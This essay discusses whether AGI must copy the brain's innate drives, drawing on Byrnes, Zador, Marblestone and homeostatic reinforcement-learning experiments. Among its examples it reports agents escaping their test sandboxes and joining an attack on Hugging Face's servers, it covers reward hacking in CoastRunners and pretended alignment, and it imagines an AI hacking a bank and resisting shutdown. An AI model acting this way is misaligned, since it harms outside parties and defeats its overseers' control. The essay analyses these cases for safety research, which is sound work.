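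One of the essay's examples shows both the strength of this argument and its limits. For more than half a century, biologists have disagreed about how cells detect movement. One model came from work on a weevil and the other from work on a rabbit, and a 2017 map of the relevant wiring in fruit flies didn't settle the matter. With two neighbouring points of light and signals of 0 or 1, simplified versions of the models are:

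```
weevil: moving_right = left_just_before * right_now
rabbit: moving_right = left_now * (1 - right_just_before)
```

An engineer who needs a motion detector can use either line. But if a light comes on at the left point and stays there, the rabbit line wrongly signals movement until the light goes off, while the weevil line doesn't. Knowing that the cells detect movement isn't enough to predict which mistake the animal will make.

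Byrnes's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He wants to copy the brain's algorithms, not its spiking neurons, and he was undecided about whether brain-inspired AGI would be better for humanity than other kinds. He agrees with neuroscientists who expect explaining the brain to take centuries, if that means describing every calculation and how neurons carry it out. But he thinks that within a few decades researchers may understand intelligence well enough to build it, which he calls a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

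### Instincts without a rationale

Byrnes is most confident about the cortex. Whatever the cortex does well should lead to better predictions or more reward, so researchers have a standard for deciding which parts of its behaviour are useful. Evolution instead selected the rules in the hypothalamus and brainstem for leaving our ancestors with more descendants on average. Byrnes's exception is an instinct that helps in 500 situations and harms in 499. An engineer can't restate the useful part of that instinct without knowing which situations it helped in, and many of them no longer occur.

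The exception causes more trouble for compassion than for hunger. An engineer who wants a kind machine doesn't care whether kindness helped our ancestors reproduce. Suppose compassion evolved because it made people look after relatives and allies. A short description of only its useful part would leave out the pity people feel for strangers on the news, which may be what the engineer wants most. The engineer would have to copy what the circuit does, including effects that had no evolutionary benefit. A short description of those effects may exist, as Byrnes's eight-line program for compassion suggests, but the argument from usefulness doesn't guarantee it.

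### Short recipes and long results

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of connection strengths, and nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people understand such a network best through its architecture, objective and learning rule, and conjecture that the same is true of brains.

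Their reason is that most of the information in a trained network comes from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones, and no short rule generates these facts. A tic-tac-toe player needs only three rules to be unbeatable, although there are 255,168 possible games. However many rules a Go player has learned, learning the missing ones would still improve their play a great deal.

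Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that neuroscience will find an equivalent of temperature and pressure, two numbers that summarise the motion of many gas molecules. Each neuron may be unique and may carry the effects of experiences since birth, whereas gas molecules are interchangeable and retain no trace of their past.

This limits what Byrnes can mean by restating a useful circuit in code. Nobody can write down the rules by which a patch of cortex recognises faces, but an engineer can write a program that learns to recognise them. The code is short because the program learns the details from data. This way of shortening the code doesn't work for an innate drive if its details come from the genome.

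| Part of the recipe | A network that recognises objects | The brain, on Byrnes's account |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers of simple units | Large-scale wiring set by the genome |
| Learning rule | One procedure for adjusting connections | A few innate learning algorithms, not yet worked out |
| Objective | One equation | Drives that might take thousands of lines |
| Data | Labelled photographs | A lifetime of experience |

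*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) divides networks into the same four parts and matches each to a question about the brain. Lillicrap and Kording expect the objective to be one of the easy parts, since in artificial networks it fits into "small human understandable equations". If Marblestone is right that evolution put much of the brain's complexity into its objectives, their analogy between artificial networks and the brain is weakest here. Lillicrap and Kording thank Marblestone for discussions, so their agreement with him on the rest isn't wholly independent.

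They do expect short models to work where the world is simple. Their example is the reflex that keeps vision steady when the head turns, which is roughly `eye_speed = -head_speed`. Thirst also looks fairly simple. Social drives deal with other people, who are much harder to summarise, but an objective can be simpler than the world it applies to. For example, the objective in Go is just to win, though nobody has managed to write down a full set of rules for how to win.

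### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the brain's complexity would hold back AI too. They were answering Kurzweil, who expected computers to overtake human intelligence by 2045. In their view, a "complexity brake" slows progress because the more researchers learn about the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their observation that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. A passage in Kling's *The Complexity Brake* contrasts a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where evolution has shaped each structure for a particular job.

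AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three routes to human-level software that Allen considered: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or creating something equivalent from scratch. He thought all three would take too long. AI Impacts says Allen's essay offers too little evidence to judge how fast any of them was progressing. In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen hadn't addressed the arguments in his book.

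Byrnes and Allen could agree about how hard the brain is to explain, but they disagree about the premise, in extracts reproduced by *Existential risk from AI*, that nobody can write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported that Allen and Greaves also pointed out, as a comparison, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight. But people built aeroplanes without simulating birds.

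Allen's "complexity brake" describes neuroscience better than it describes AI. The 2023 cell atlases found thousands of types of neuron, especially in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where his picture of specialised structures fits best. Meanwhile, AI researchers made rapid progress without a deep theory of cognition.

*The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience*, from the research company Galois, makes a more recent version of the objection. It lists features of brains that artificial networks leave out, including neurons that can each solve small logic problems and non-neuronal cells that take part in learning. It argues that if AGI has to be brain-like, researchers will need theories at a level between single neurons and whole brain regions, and that few such theories exist. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such a theory could ever explain complex abilities.

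One of Galois's examples supports Byrnes's view. Galois writes that the visual area V1 has 50 types of interneuron, but the matching paper in the essay's reference list is about the spinal cord, where a class of neurons is also called V1. The variety is therefore in a region that runs innate movements, as Byrnes would expect, and is weak evidence about the cortex. Galois also concedes that AGI may not need to resemble the brain at all, since people didn't need to study horse physiology to replace horses with cars.

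### Which drives a capable AGI needs

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would need a steering subsystem, but a much smaller one than ours. The first drive he suggests including is curiosity. An agent that starts out knowing nothing may never find its first reward by chance, as happened to early programs that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Researchers made progress on the game by also rewarding programs for encountering something new. Byrnes thinks engineers could switch this drive off later, because a competent agent will have learned that finding things out helps it reach its other goals.

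Curiosity alone could lead an agent to spend forever studying Rule 110 or the shapes of clouds. Byrnes therefore suspects that AGI also needs a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology. Newborn babies already seem to have something similar for faces and speech. An invented version of the whole set is short:

```
reward = task_score
if early_in_training:
    reward = reward + a * surprise
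    if speech_heard or face_seen: pay_attention()
```

Existing software can detect speech, and `surprise` can be the difference between what the agent predicted and what it observed. A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity belongs to the steering subsystem, given that the cortex makes the predictions. He replied that the cortex must supply a signal, but that he finds it more natural to group the circuit that turns that signal into reward with the brainstem and hypothalamus. These lines also omit some signals that he expects AGI to need to help set up the learning subsystem, and he says he may have missed other requirements.

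Byrnes lists compassion, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness among the things a capable AGI could do without. His main evidence is that people with very different social instincts can be highly intelligent. He says he has known several high-functioning sociopaths well, and that they understood science and other people and carried out elaborate plans. They could also say correctly what is honourable without being moved by it. He cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, in which a person who taught empathy to psychopaths concludes that the classes mainly helped them fake it. Byrnes adds that people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM who has no amygdala, also have general intelligence.

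These cases show that intelligence doesn't require every social drive at its usual strength, but not that it can develop without any. Byrnes notes that sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, and he thinks they have the same circuits as everyone else, but with different settings. They also grew up among people who talked to them and taught them. A population of only sociopaths might never have built schools or laboratories, though an AGI could learn from the ones we have. Byrnes describes only high-functioning sociopaths, so his examples can't show how often weak social drives hold people back.

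Autism is harder to interpret. It doesn't imply a lack of compassion, and autistic people's abilities vary widely, with some never learning to speak. Some psychologists think that paying less attention to people early in life can slow language learning. If so, autism supports Byrnes's suggestion that AGI needs a drive to attend to people. But it also makes his distinction between necessary and optional drives less clear, because attention to people is a social instinct. His program for compassion begins with the same detectors for faces and voices. An engineer could install those detectors and leave out the line that makes a friend's happiness rewarding, which is the combination Byrnes worries about.

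### Capability before kindness

Byrnes thinks finding a steering subsystem good enough for AGI might take years, or might take a competent researcher only a couple of tries. The social drives would take longer. In the discussion below his 2020 essay, he said that understanding them would be "awfully helpful" for making AGI safe, but harder than understanding the cortex. Even a complete account of these drives would protect people only if developers chose to use it. On this view, engineers will probably work out how the cortex learns first, then build a capable agent, and only later find out how compassion works.

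Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who also studies the cortex, argues that an artificial cortex without human drives would have no wish to harm anyone. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone, because it wouldn't do anything useful. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he gives the example of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. If its reward were always 0, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

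Developers therefore have to reward something, and the obvious choice is whatever they want more of. Byrnes imagines a company that rewards its AI for increasing a bank balance. This would work well while the AI was moderately clever. A cleverer one might discover that it could borrow the money or break into the bank's website, and that it could do more of this if nobody could switch it off. The danger is that the description for capability may be four lines that researchers can find by trial and error, while the one for kindness may be longer, and a mistake in it might not show up until the agent is powerful.

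### Language models took another route

Two of the essay's examples of unexplained simplicity have been resolved since 2020. In 2024, mathematicians found that the answer to the five-state program problem is 4,098. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Neither result undermines Byrnes's main argument, and he expected the Riemann hypothesis to have an explanation. But he also argued that parts of the brain are inscrutable for practical purposes, and that depends partly on the abilities of the people or AI systems trying to understand them.

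Large language models are a more serious test. Most of their training teaches them to predict the next word or part of a word in a text by reducing −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Later training rewards them for things such as giving answers that people prefer. They show that engineers can produce wide-ranging abilities without copying the hypothalamus or explaining the brain, and they fit Lillicrap and Kording's view that a short recipe can produce a system that people can't interpret.

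Language models are weaker evidence that a mind can do without drives. People wrote the training text because they were curious, lonely, proud or in love, and they mostly wrote about things that matter to people. A model trained on that text therefore doesn't need an innate mechanism for attending to human affairs. It can also imitate kindness without any rule that makes another person's happiness rewarding. This gives engineers an alternative to copying the social drives, at least for systems that learn mainly by imitation.

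Byrnes doesn't expect the alternative to work for brain-like AGI. He accepts that language models can arguably follow instructions in a common-sense way, but thinks this comes from imitation, which also stops them from figuring things out far beyond what people already know. In January 2026, he wrote that the models of the time were not AGI and fell "wildly, comically short" of his test, which was to found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help.

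In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) took the opposite view the following month. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, where all four authors work, they require about as much breadth and depth as an individual person has. They don't require a body, perfect reliability or the ability to act independently. They describe three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two.

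Much of this dispute is about what the word means. Almost nobody could pass Byrnes's company test alone, and he is thinking of what humans achieve together over many years. The test also takes years to run, so no model released in 2026 could have passed it yet. But the evidence has moved toward Chen and Belkin's side since February. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a strong candidate for their third level. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, though they might not.

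### Will anyone still need a brain-like design?

In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) still holds that the cortex runs a learning algorithm different from language models and more powerful. In the previous year's edition, Byrnes had also written that someone will eventually reverse-engineer this algorithm or reinvent something like it.

Byrnes explains one difference in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, from March 2026. A person who spends 20 years in a new career ends up with a changed brain. A language model normally stops changing its connection strengths when training ends, and afterwards can only use the text in front of it, including its own notes. Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it couldn't build on what it read, because each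 idea depends on several others, and the model would have to work through them all again in a limited number of steps for every word it writes.

A commenter replied that the model could take any number of steps by writing explanations for itself and reading them back. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more pages of a textbook the model doesn't understand. The commenter thought that further training might teach a model to write notes better suited to its own use, and that AI research might not require such deep new learning. Nobody had run the experiment when they wrote. Byrnes also cited mathematicians' view that language models hadn't produced useful new concepts, but that was eight months before the Riemann proof, so it is poor evidence about current models.

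Even if Byrnes is right about this limit, developers may remove it without copying the brain. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks continual learning may be easier than it looks. *My research agenda and work* describes language models with added learning and planning systems as the most likely route to an AI capable of taking control, but acknowledges that Byrnes's kind of AGI could overtake them.

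Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argued in May 2026 that needing new methods wouldn't delay AI much. Its rule of thumb is that if the last breakthrough came *t* years ago, the chance of another within *x* years is *x*/(*t* + *x*). The design behind language models was nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. This is a rough guess based on a single interval, but it overlaps with Byrnes's forecast of superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years. Byrnes allows that such AGI could arrive sooner or later than that.

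The order that Byrnes fears also depends on AI not helping much with the neuroscience, and AI already helps with some of it. Researchers built the fruit fly connectome behind recent simulations by using machine learning to trace neurons through huge stacks of microscope images, with people correcting the errors. A language model could also read the published experiments on hundreds of other groups of neurons and try to write down rules that fit them, as Byrnes did for AgRP neurons.

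For many groups, though, no one has run those experiments yet, and AI can speed up the analysis more easily than the work with animals. In the high-fat diet study, researchers had to feed the mice for ten weeks before they could see which of the animals' hunger signals had recovered.

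## Artificial agents with built-in drives

Designers can start with existing short descriptions without waiting for more animal experiments. Several groups have applied Keramati and Gutkin's formula, which rewards an agent for getting closer to its set points, to agents in small simulated worlds. The formula has helped these agents look after themselves and, with one extra term, each other. But it is a general rule about needs, and the designers didn't copy the details of any particular circuit, such as how AgRP neurons become less active at the sight of food. Most people who want AI to have brain-like drives also have far more capable systems in mind.

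### What the proposals would copy

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test, each supposedly sealed in its own environment. They got out and began communicating, and roughly 700 joined a several-day attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), Anthony Zador, who proposed the genomic bottleneck, argues that the agents knew they were doing wrong but didn't care. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but went back to work when another urged it on, and almost none of the agents tried to alert a human.

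Zador defines a system as knowing that an action is harmful if it represents that fact somewhere, and as caring if the fact changes what it does. Developers reward language models for helpful, harmless behaviour only in a final round of training. The essay describes this training as a veneer that people can easily strip away. In brains, by contrast, a small set of wants durably controls a much larger cognitive system.

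Hunger fits this description well, since a small population of AgRP neurons can make even a well-fed mouse look for food. The neurons' control may be durable because they keep signaling for as long as the mouse lives, whereas a language model's final round of training usually ends before its public release. But the Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence for built-in drives than it looks, because people have a full set of drives and they too sometimes object to a plan, then go along with it when a colleague insists. A desire for approval could make this more likely.

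Marblestone's essay in Asterisk divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the architectures and learning rules but have barely explored the signals. One of his examples is a young songbird, which memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to the memorised song or farther from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so the bird performs the song without changing it. As code, the rule is short:

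```
if practising_alone:
    reward = closeness(note_sung, note_remembered)
```

An engineer could use this rule to make an agent learn from a stored example and stop adjusting itself during an important performance. But the bird must first learn what to put in `note_remembered`, and Marblestone thinks the steering subsystem can't do this alone. He thinks the main challenge for AI is designing a steering subsystem that leads to prosocial rather than selfish motives. He expects a proper test of Byrnes's theory to take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

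The 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes working out the brain's cost functions and installing modified versions in AI agents. One way to look for them is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. However, several reward functions often explain the same behaviour. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, for example, a bonus for tasty food has the same effect as a higher set point, but only while the food's nutritional content stays the same. An engineer who chose the wrong explanation might not notice the error until the nutritional content changed.

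In 2025, Byrnes called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. Researchers usually choose a reward that makes an agent good at a task. Byrnes wants more of them to ask what goals a very capable agent would develop by learning from that reward. He thinks a reward based only on visible behaviour would teach such an agent to avoid getting caught misbehaving. Human social drives also respond to thoughts, so a person can feel bad just considering betraying a friend.

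Chen and Macosko, who proposed the scaling law for cell types, would give an AI many drives that oppose each other, instead of feedback added after training. This may not conflict with Zador's "small set", because even a few hundred drives would be few compared with billions of learned connections. But having many drives would make the designer's job much harder, because each new drive could interact badly with any of the others.

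In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador also notes that humans have harnessed the social instincts of other species through domestication, and suggests using those instincts as inspiration for AI alignment. Breeders changed how animals treat people by choosing which ones reproduced, without having to describe a drive or know anything about the hypothalamus. But they had many generations to correct mistakes, and the animals weren't intelligent enough to hide their aggression when a breeder was present.

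### One learner or several

*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes an experiment in which a plain reward for capturing food failed to produce homeostatic behaviour. Such a reward is the same whether the agent is starving or full. Keramati and Gutkin's formula solves this problem by rewarding food only until the agent reaches its set point.

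An agent with several needs also has to choose between them. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of choosing. The agents lived on a grid with a different resource near each corner, and could see only the squares next to them. Each agent had four internal levels, which all started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 per step. Staying in one corner would fill one level while the other three ran down.

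One design used a single network and rewarded it for reducing the combined drive. The other, a modular agent, used four smaller networks, each with a reward for just one need. The modular agent added up the four networks' predictions of future reward for each possible move and usually chose the move with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million parameters and learned during a single run of 30,000 steps.

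The single network needed a long initial period of partly random movement, and did better as the researchers extended this period toward 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well as the best single networks, or better, with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need leads the agent to explore in ways that help it meet the others. When the network for one need moves the agent toward a corner, the other three networks learn about a place they wouldn't have directed it to.

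Halfway through another set of runs, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels steady, but the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover. The researchers had expected separate networks to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but the arithmetic of the reward may be part of the reason. They used exponents of 4 and 2, so if an agent is 1 unit short of one resource and has no other needs, correcting the shortage earns a reward of 1. If another level is stuck 15 units too high, the same correction earns only

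√(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002

The single network then earns almost no reward for meeting its other needs, while each module still earns its full reward. The experiment therefore compared two reward functions as well as two arrangements of networks. Letting a pressing need shrink other rewards is useful if the agent can do something about that need, but harmful if it can't.

A later study from the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that modular agents also coped well as the number of conflicting needs increased. A long list of drives may therefore be workable, because a programmer could add a need by adding a module. But in the 2022 world, each resource affected only one level. In mice, eating increases thirst and hunger increases aggression, so a new module could disturb the old ones.

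The modular design also avoids one of Byrnes's objections to Slime Mold Time Mold's voting governors, that a governor with no error to correct can't influence a decision. A module that votes based on predicted future reward could vote against drinking now to avoid needing a toilet later. The 2022 agents couldn't plan that far ahead, because a reward ten steps away counted only a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

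### Agents that feed each other

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man used the same approach to study helping in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. In their simplest world, based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, one agent has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. An agent that cares only about its own energy should never share, because eating protects it from the next drop.

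Letting the agent see its partner's energy made no difference. Agents learned to share only when the researchers added the partner's drive to the agent's own:

```
drive = own_drive + 0.5 * partner_drive
```

An agent's drive is about 3 when its energy is low and nearly zero when it is high. With the partner's drive weighted at 0.5, feeding a hungry partner therefore reduces the combined drive by about 1.5. Going without a meal gives a well-fed agent a 10% chance of its own drive rising by 3, or about 0.3 on average. Counting only the next step, sharing would be worthwhile at any weight above about 0.1. Yoshida and Man tested only 0.5, so their results don't show how agents behave near that threshold.

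Coupled agents that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food often and gave more than their partner needed. Those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry. In another world, accidents sometimes left an agent unable to move, and coupled agents learned to bring food to a stranded partner.

Yoshida and Man then made the agents work out each other's needs. Each agent displayed an "emotional expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent with access to food trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to its partner. This is a simple version of the central step in Byrnes's account of compassion, in which a predictor learns from a person's own pleasure and then reads someone else's. In a world where the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions, the pair survived for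 the following average number of steps:

| How the partner's expression affected the agent | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saw it, but its drive didn't change | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| It changed the agent's drive, but the agent didn't see it | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The ranges come from two versions of the test, in which the agent saw either the raw expression or the decoded one. A partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the agents in the top row can hardly have fed their partners at all. Coupled agents also shared food when the decoder was untrained and its readings were essentially arbitrary, which Yoshida and Man couldn't fully explain. Long survival alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has read its partner correctly.

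The simulation also made reading emotions easier than it would be for an AI among people. Both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way, but an AI wouldn't have a human face or body, so a decoder trained on its own states might misread ours. The program also kept the partner's expression separate from the agent's own, which in Byrnes's account requires a shift of attention and a gate. The agent with the food could change its partner's expression only by feeding the partner. If it could have edited the expression directly, the coupled drive would have rewarded that just as much.

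### Language models asked to keep a balance

A designer can also describe set points to a language model in words, without changing its reward function. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this on long tasks with simplified observations. In some tasks, the model had to keep quantities near a target, and both too much and too little counted as failure. In others, it had to balance several goals with no upper limit.

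The models often kept a sensible balance at first, but in some runs they later increased one quantity without limit and neglected the rest. One possible explanation is that a model gradually starts to continue the pattern of its own recent actions instead of returning to its instructions. Another is that models tend to fall back on maximising a single thing. An animal has some protection against getting stuck in a pattern of recent actions, because its hunger signal changes as it eats, whether or not it remembers its original goal.

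These results concern instructions rather than drives, since nobody had trained the models with rewards for keeping the quantities in balance. Models newer than those of 2025 may also do better. But the failures suggest that a model can be given a correct description of a need and still not act on it for long.

### A drive made of twenty numbers

Agents built on language models usually depend on software that sets their goals and controls when they start, retry and stop. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes replacing part of this software with a separate drive that keeps adapting. The drive, or "id", would determine what is worth pursuing, and a language model, the "ego", would work out how to pursue it. Shkolnikov doesn't claim that either part works the way psychoanalysts believed the id and ego do.

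Shkolnikov tested only a very small drive, without a language model. In his virtual Petri dish, a controller with 20 adjustable numbers helps move a simulated body. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller takes over the same body. Controllers get no reward for approaching food, but those that stay near it last longer and leave more copies. Shkolnikov acknowledges that this gives the population a fitness criterion, even though the controllers never receive it.

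In one world, the controllers had to use their sensors to stay near moving food. The share of time they spent near it rose from 3% to 68%, 74% and 86% in three runs, compared with 67% for a controller Shkolnikov wrote by hand and 41% for the best constant push. When he then reversed the left and right food signals, controllers that could no longer mutate steered the wrong way and spent less than 1% of their time near food, while those still evolving recovered. When he instead moved the food to a different source, evolving populations reached 54–80%, compared with 17–43% for populations that could no longer mutate.

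The frozen controllers illustrate how fixed, built-in rules can become harmful when the surroundings change. But the experiment only weakly supports the larger design. Three runs per condition are too few to show much about how reliably the drives adapt. The controllers also can't observe their remaining lifetime, so they have nothing like the `need` variable in the program for AgRP neurons and are closer to evolved reflexes than to hunger. Shkolnikov says he hasn't tested the combination of drive and language model, or the safeguards he thinks it would require.

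### Agents that exploit their drives

In Shkolnikov's first world, a weak automatic force pushed the body toward the food's estimated position, and he intended the controllers to improve on this by steering with their sensors. Instead, evolution produced a nearly constant backward push. This kept the body so slow that its heading stopped updating, and the body settled just inside the feeding area. Evolution stayed with this easy solution even though a handwritten controller that steered with the sensors did better.

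Agents trained on explicit rewards can also earn them without doing what their designers intended. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, and it didn't finish the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

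The game's reward was a very compact description of racing well, and it left out most of what the designers wanted. Several drives that limit each other, as Chen and Macosko suggest, might have worked better:

```
reward = min(points, enough) - damage + finish_bonus
```

Under this invented rule, circling earns no more reward once the boat has enough points, and fires always reduce the reward. Each term is easy to think of after watching the boat. Evolution also added its terms after countless animals had failed without them. But the designer of a very capable agent might have to choose the right terms before seeing the first serious exploit.

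Limits and set points don't entirely remove the problem either. An agent that needs to keep a level at 5 has no reason to push it to 500, but it may still have a reason to hoard supplies, or keep everyone else away from them, in case the level falls later.

### Old drives in new surroundings

People also exploit their own drives. For most of human history, a sweet taste was a good sign of useful calories, and sweet food was scarce. Now sugar is cheap, and saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories. People have drives that oppose overeating, but many still eat more sugar than is good for them. A system with many opposing drives can therefore still be exploited, even after evolution has tuned those drives for millions of years.

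*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses people to illustrate a problem in training AI. Evolution optimised humans to leave more offspring, but they act on their own objectives, such as pleasure, love and curiosity. A neural network may also develop its own objective, because training only requires that objective to give good results on the training data. If every dog in a set of training pictures is white, a network can do well by treating white animals as dogs. The book warns that a model that has its own objective and understands it is being trained might pretend to be aligned so that training doesn't change that objective.

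A designer who copies drives from the brain could fail in two ways. The drive might reward something other than what the designer wants, just as sweetness doesn't always indicate nutrition. Or the agent might learn to want something other than what the drive rewards, as a miser comes to love money for its own sake. Continued training can correct some of these learned wants because the reward function can keep adjusting the agent, whereas evolution can't adjust a living brain. But more training won't fix a drive that rewards the wrong thing.

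People in modern cities have far fewer children than they could, but they still get hungry and lonely, and most parents love the children they have. These evolved drives have lasted through enormous changes in how people live, even where they no longer serve reproduction, which supports Zador's claim that built-in drives are durable. That is encouraging for a designer who wants an AI to care about people for their own sake. But the code for such a drive can refer only to things a program can detect, such as smiles and kind words, and an agent could learn to produce those without helping anyone.

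### Whether a drive needs a body

A single term in a reward function could make an agent care in Zador's sense, provided the term changes what the agent does. *AGI Needs Hunger* sets a higher standard for caring. It argues that current AI systems optimise goals that people specify, without any pressure of their own to persist, adapt or care. They lack this pressure, according to the paper, because they don't face metabolic scarcity, whereas every living thing must keep obtaining energy or die. On this view, copying the brain's reward function would leave out why rewards matter to an animal. A program can run `energy = energy - 1`, but nothing is at stake unless someone decides what happens when `energy` reaches zero.

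A programmer can build in consequences for neglecting a need. In one of Yoshida and Man's simulated worlds, agents that ran too low on energy lost the ability to move, which made it harder to get more. Some philosophers would say this still doesn't matter to the program, and no test of its behaviour could prove them wrong. An engineer who only needs an agent to behave well can leave that question open, unless agents with something at stake turn out to behave more reliably in unfamiliar situations. The experiments so far don't test this, but they suggest that a vulnerable body isn't enough to produce kindness, because agents whose drives weren't coupled to their partners' let those partners starve.

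A need to survive could also make an AI more dangerous. Byrnes is sceptical about giving robots a drive to recharge their own batteries, because robots may eventually become very powerful and he doesn't want them to have motives that compete with acting ethically or doing what a supervisor wants. A robot with a drive to avoid running out of power has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If caring does depend on having a life to lose, designers might not be able to build an AI that cares without also making it resist shutdown.

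### Adding drives to models that already exist

Developers don't train today's leading models from scratch on rewards like these. Shkolnikov's design therefore leaves the language model unchanged and attaches a drive to it. That would be easier than training a new model, but the language model would keep any tendencies it had learned from text and earlier training, and the drive might be easy to detach.

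If the final round of training changes a model's behavior only superficially, using a more brain-like reward in that round may improve the behavior but leave the change superficial. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a small language model, rewarding one for avoiding harm throughout its training and giving the other the same total reward at the end. They could then try to train the harm avoidance out of both and see which lost it sooner. If both lost it equally fast, Zador's comparison with hunger would be less useful to people who build language models.

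The early reward would have to detect harm before the model had learned what any of its words meant. Evolution solved the same problem in newborn babies with crude innate detectors. An engineer could have an older language model score the new model's text, but the new model would then learn to produce text that the older one misinterprets and scores too highly.
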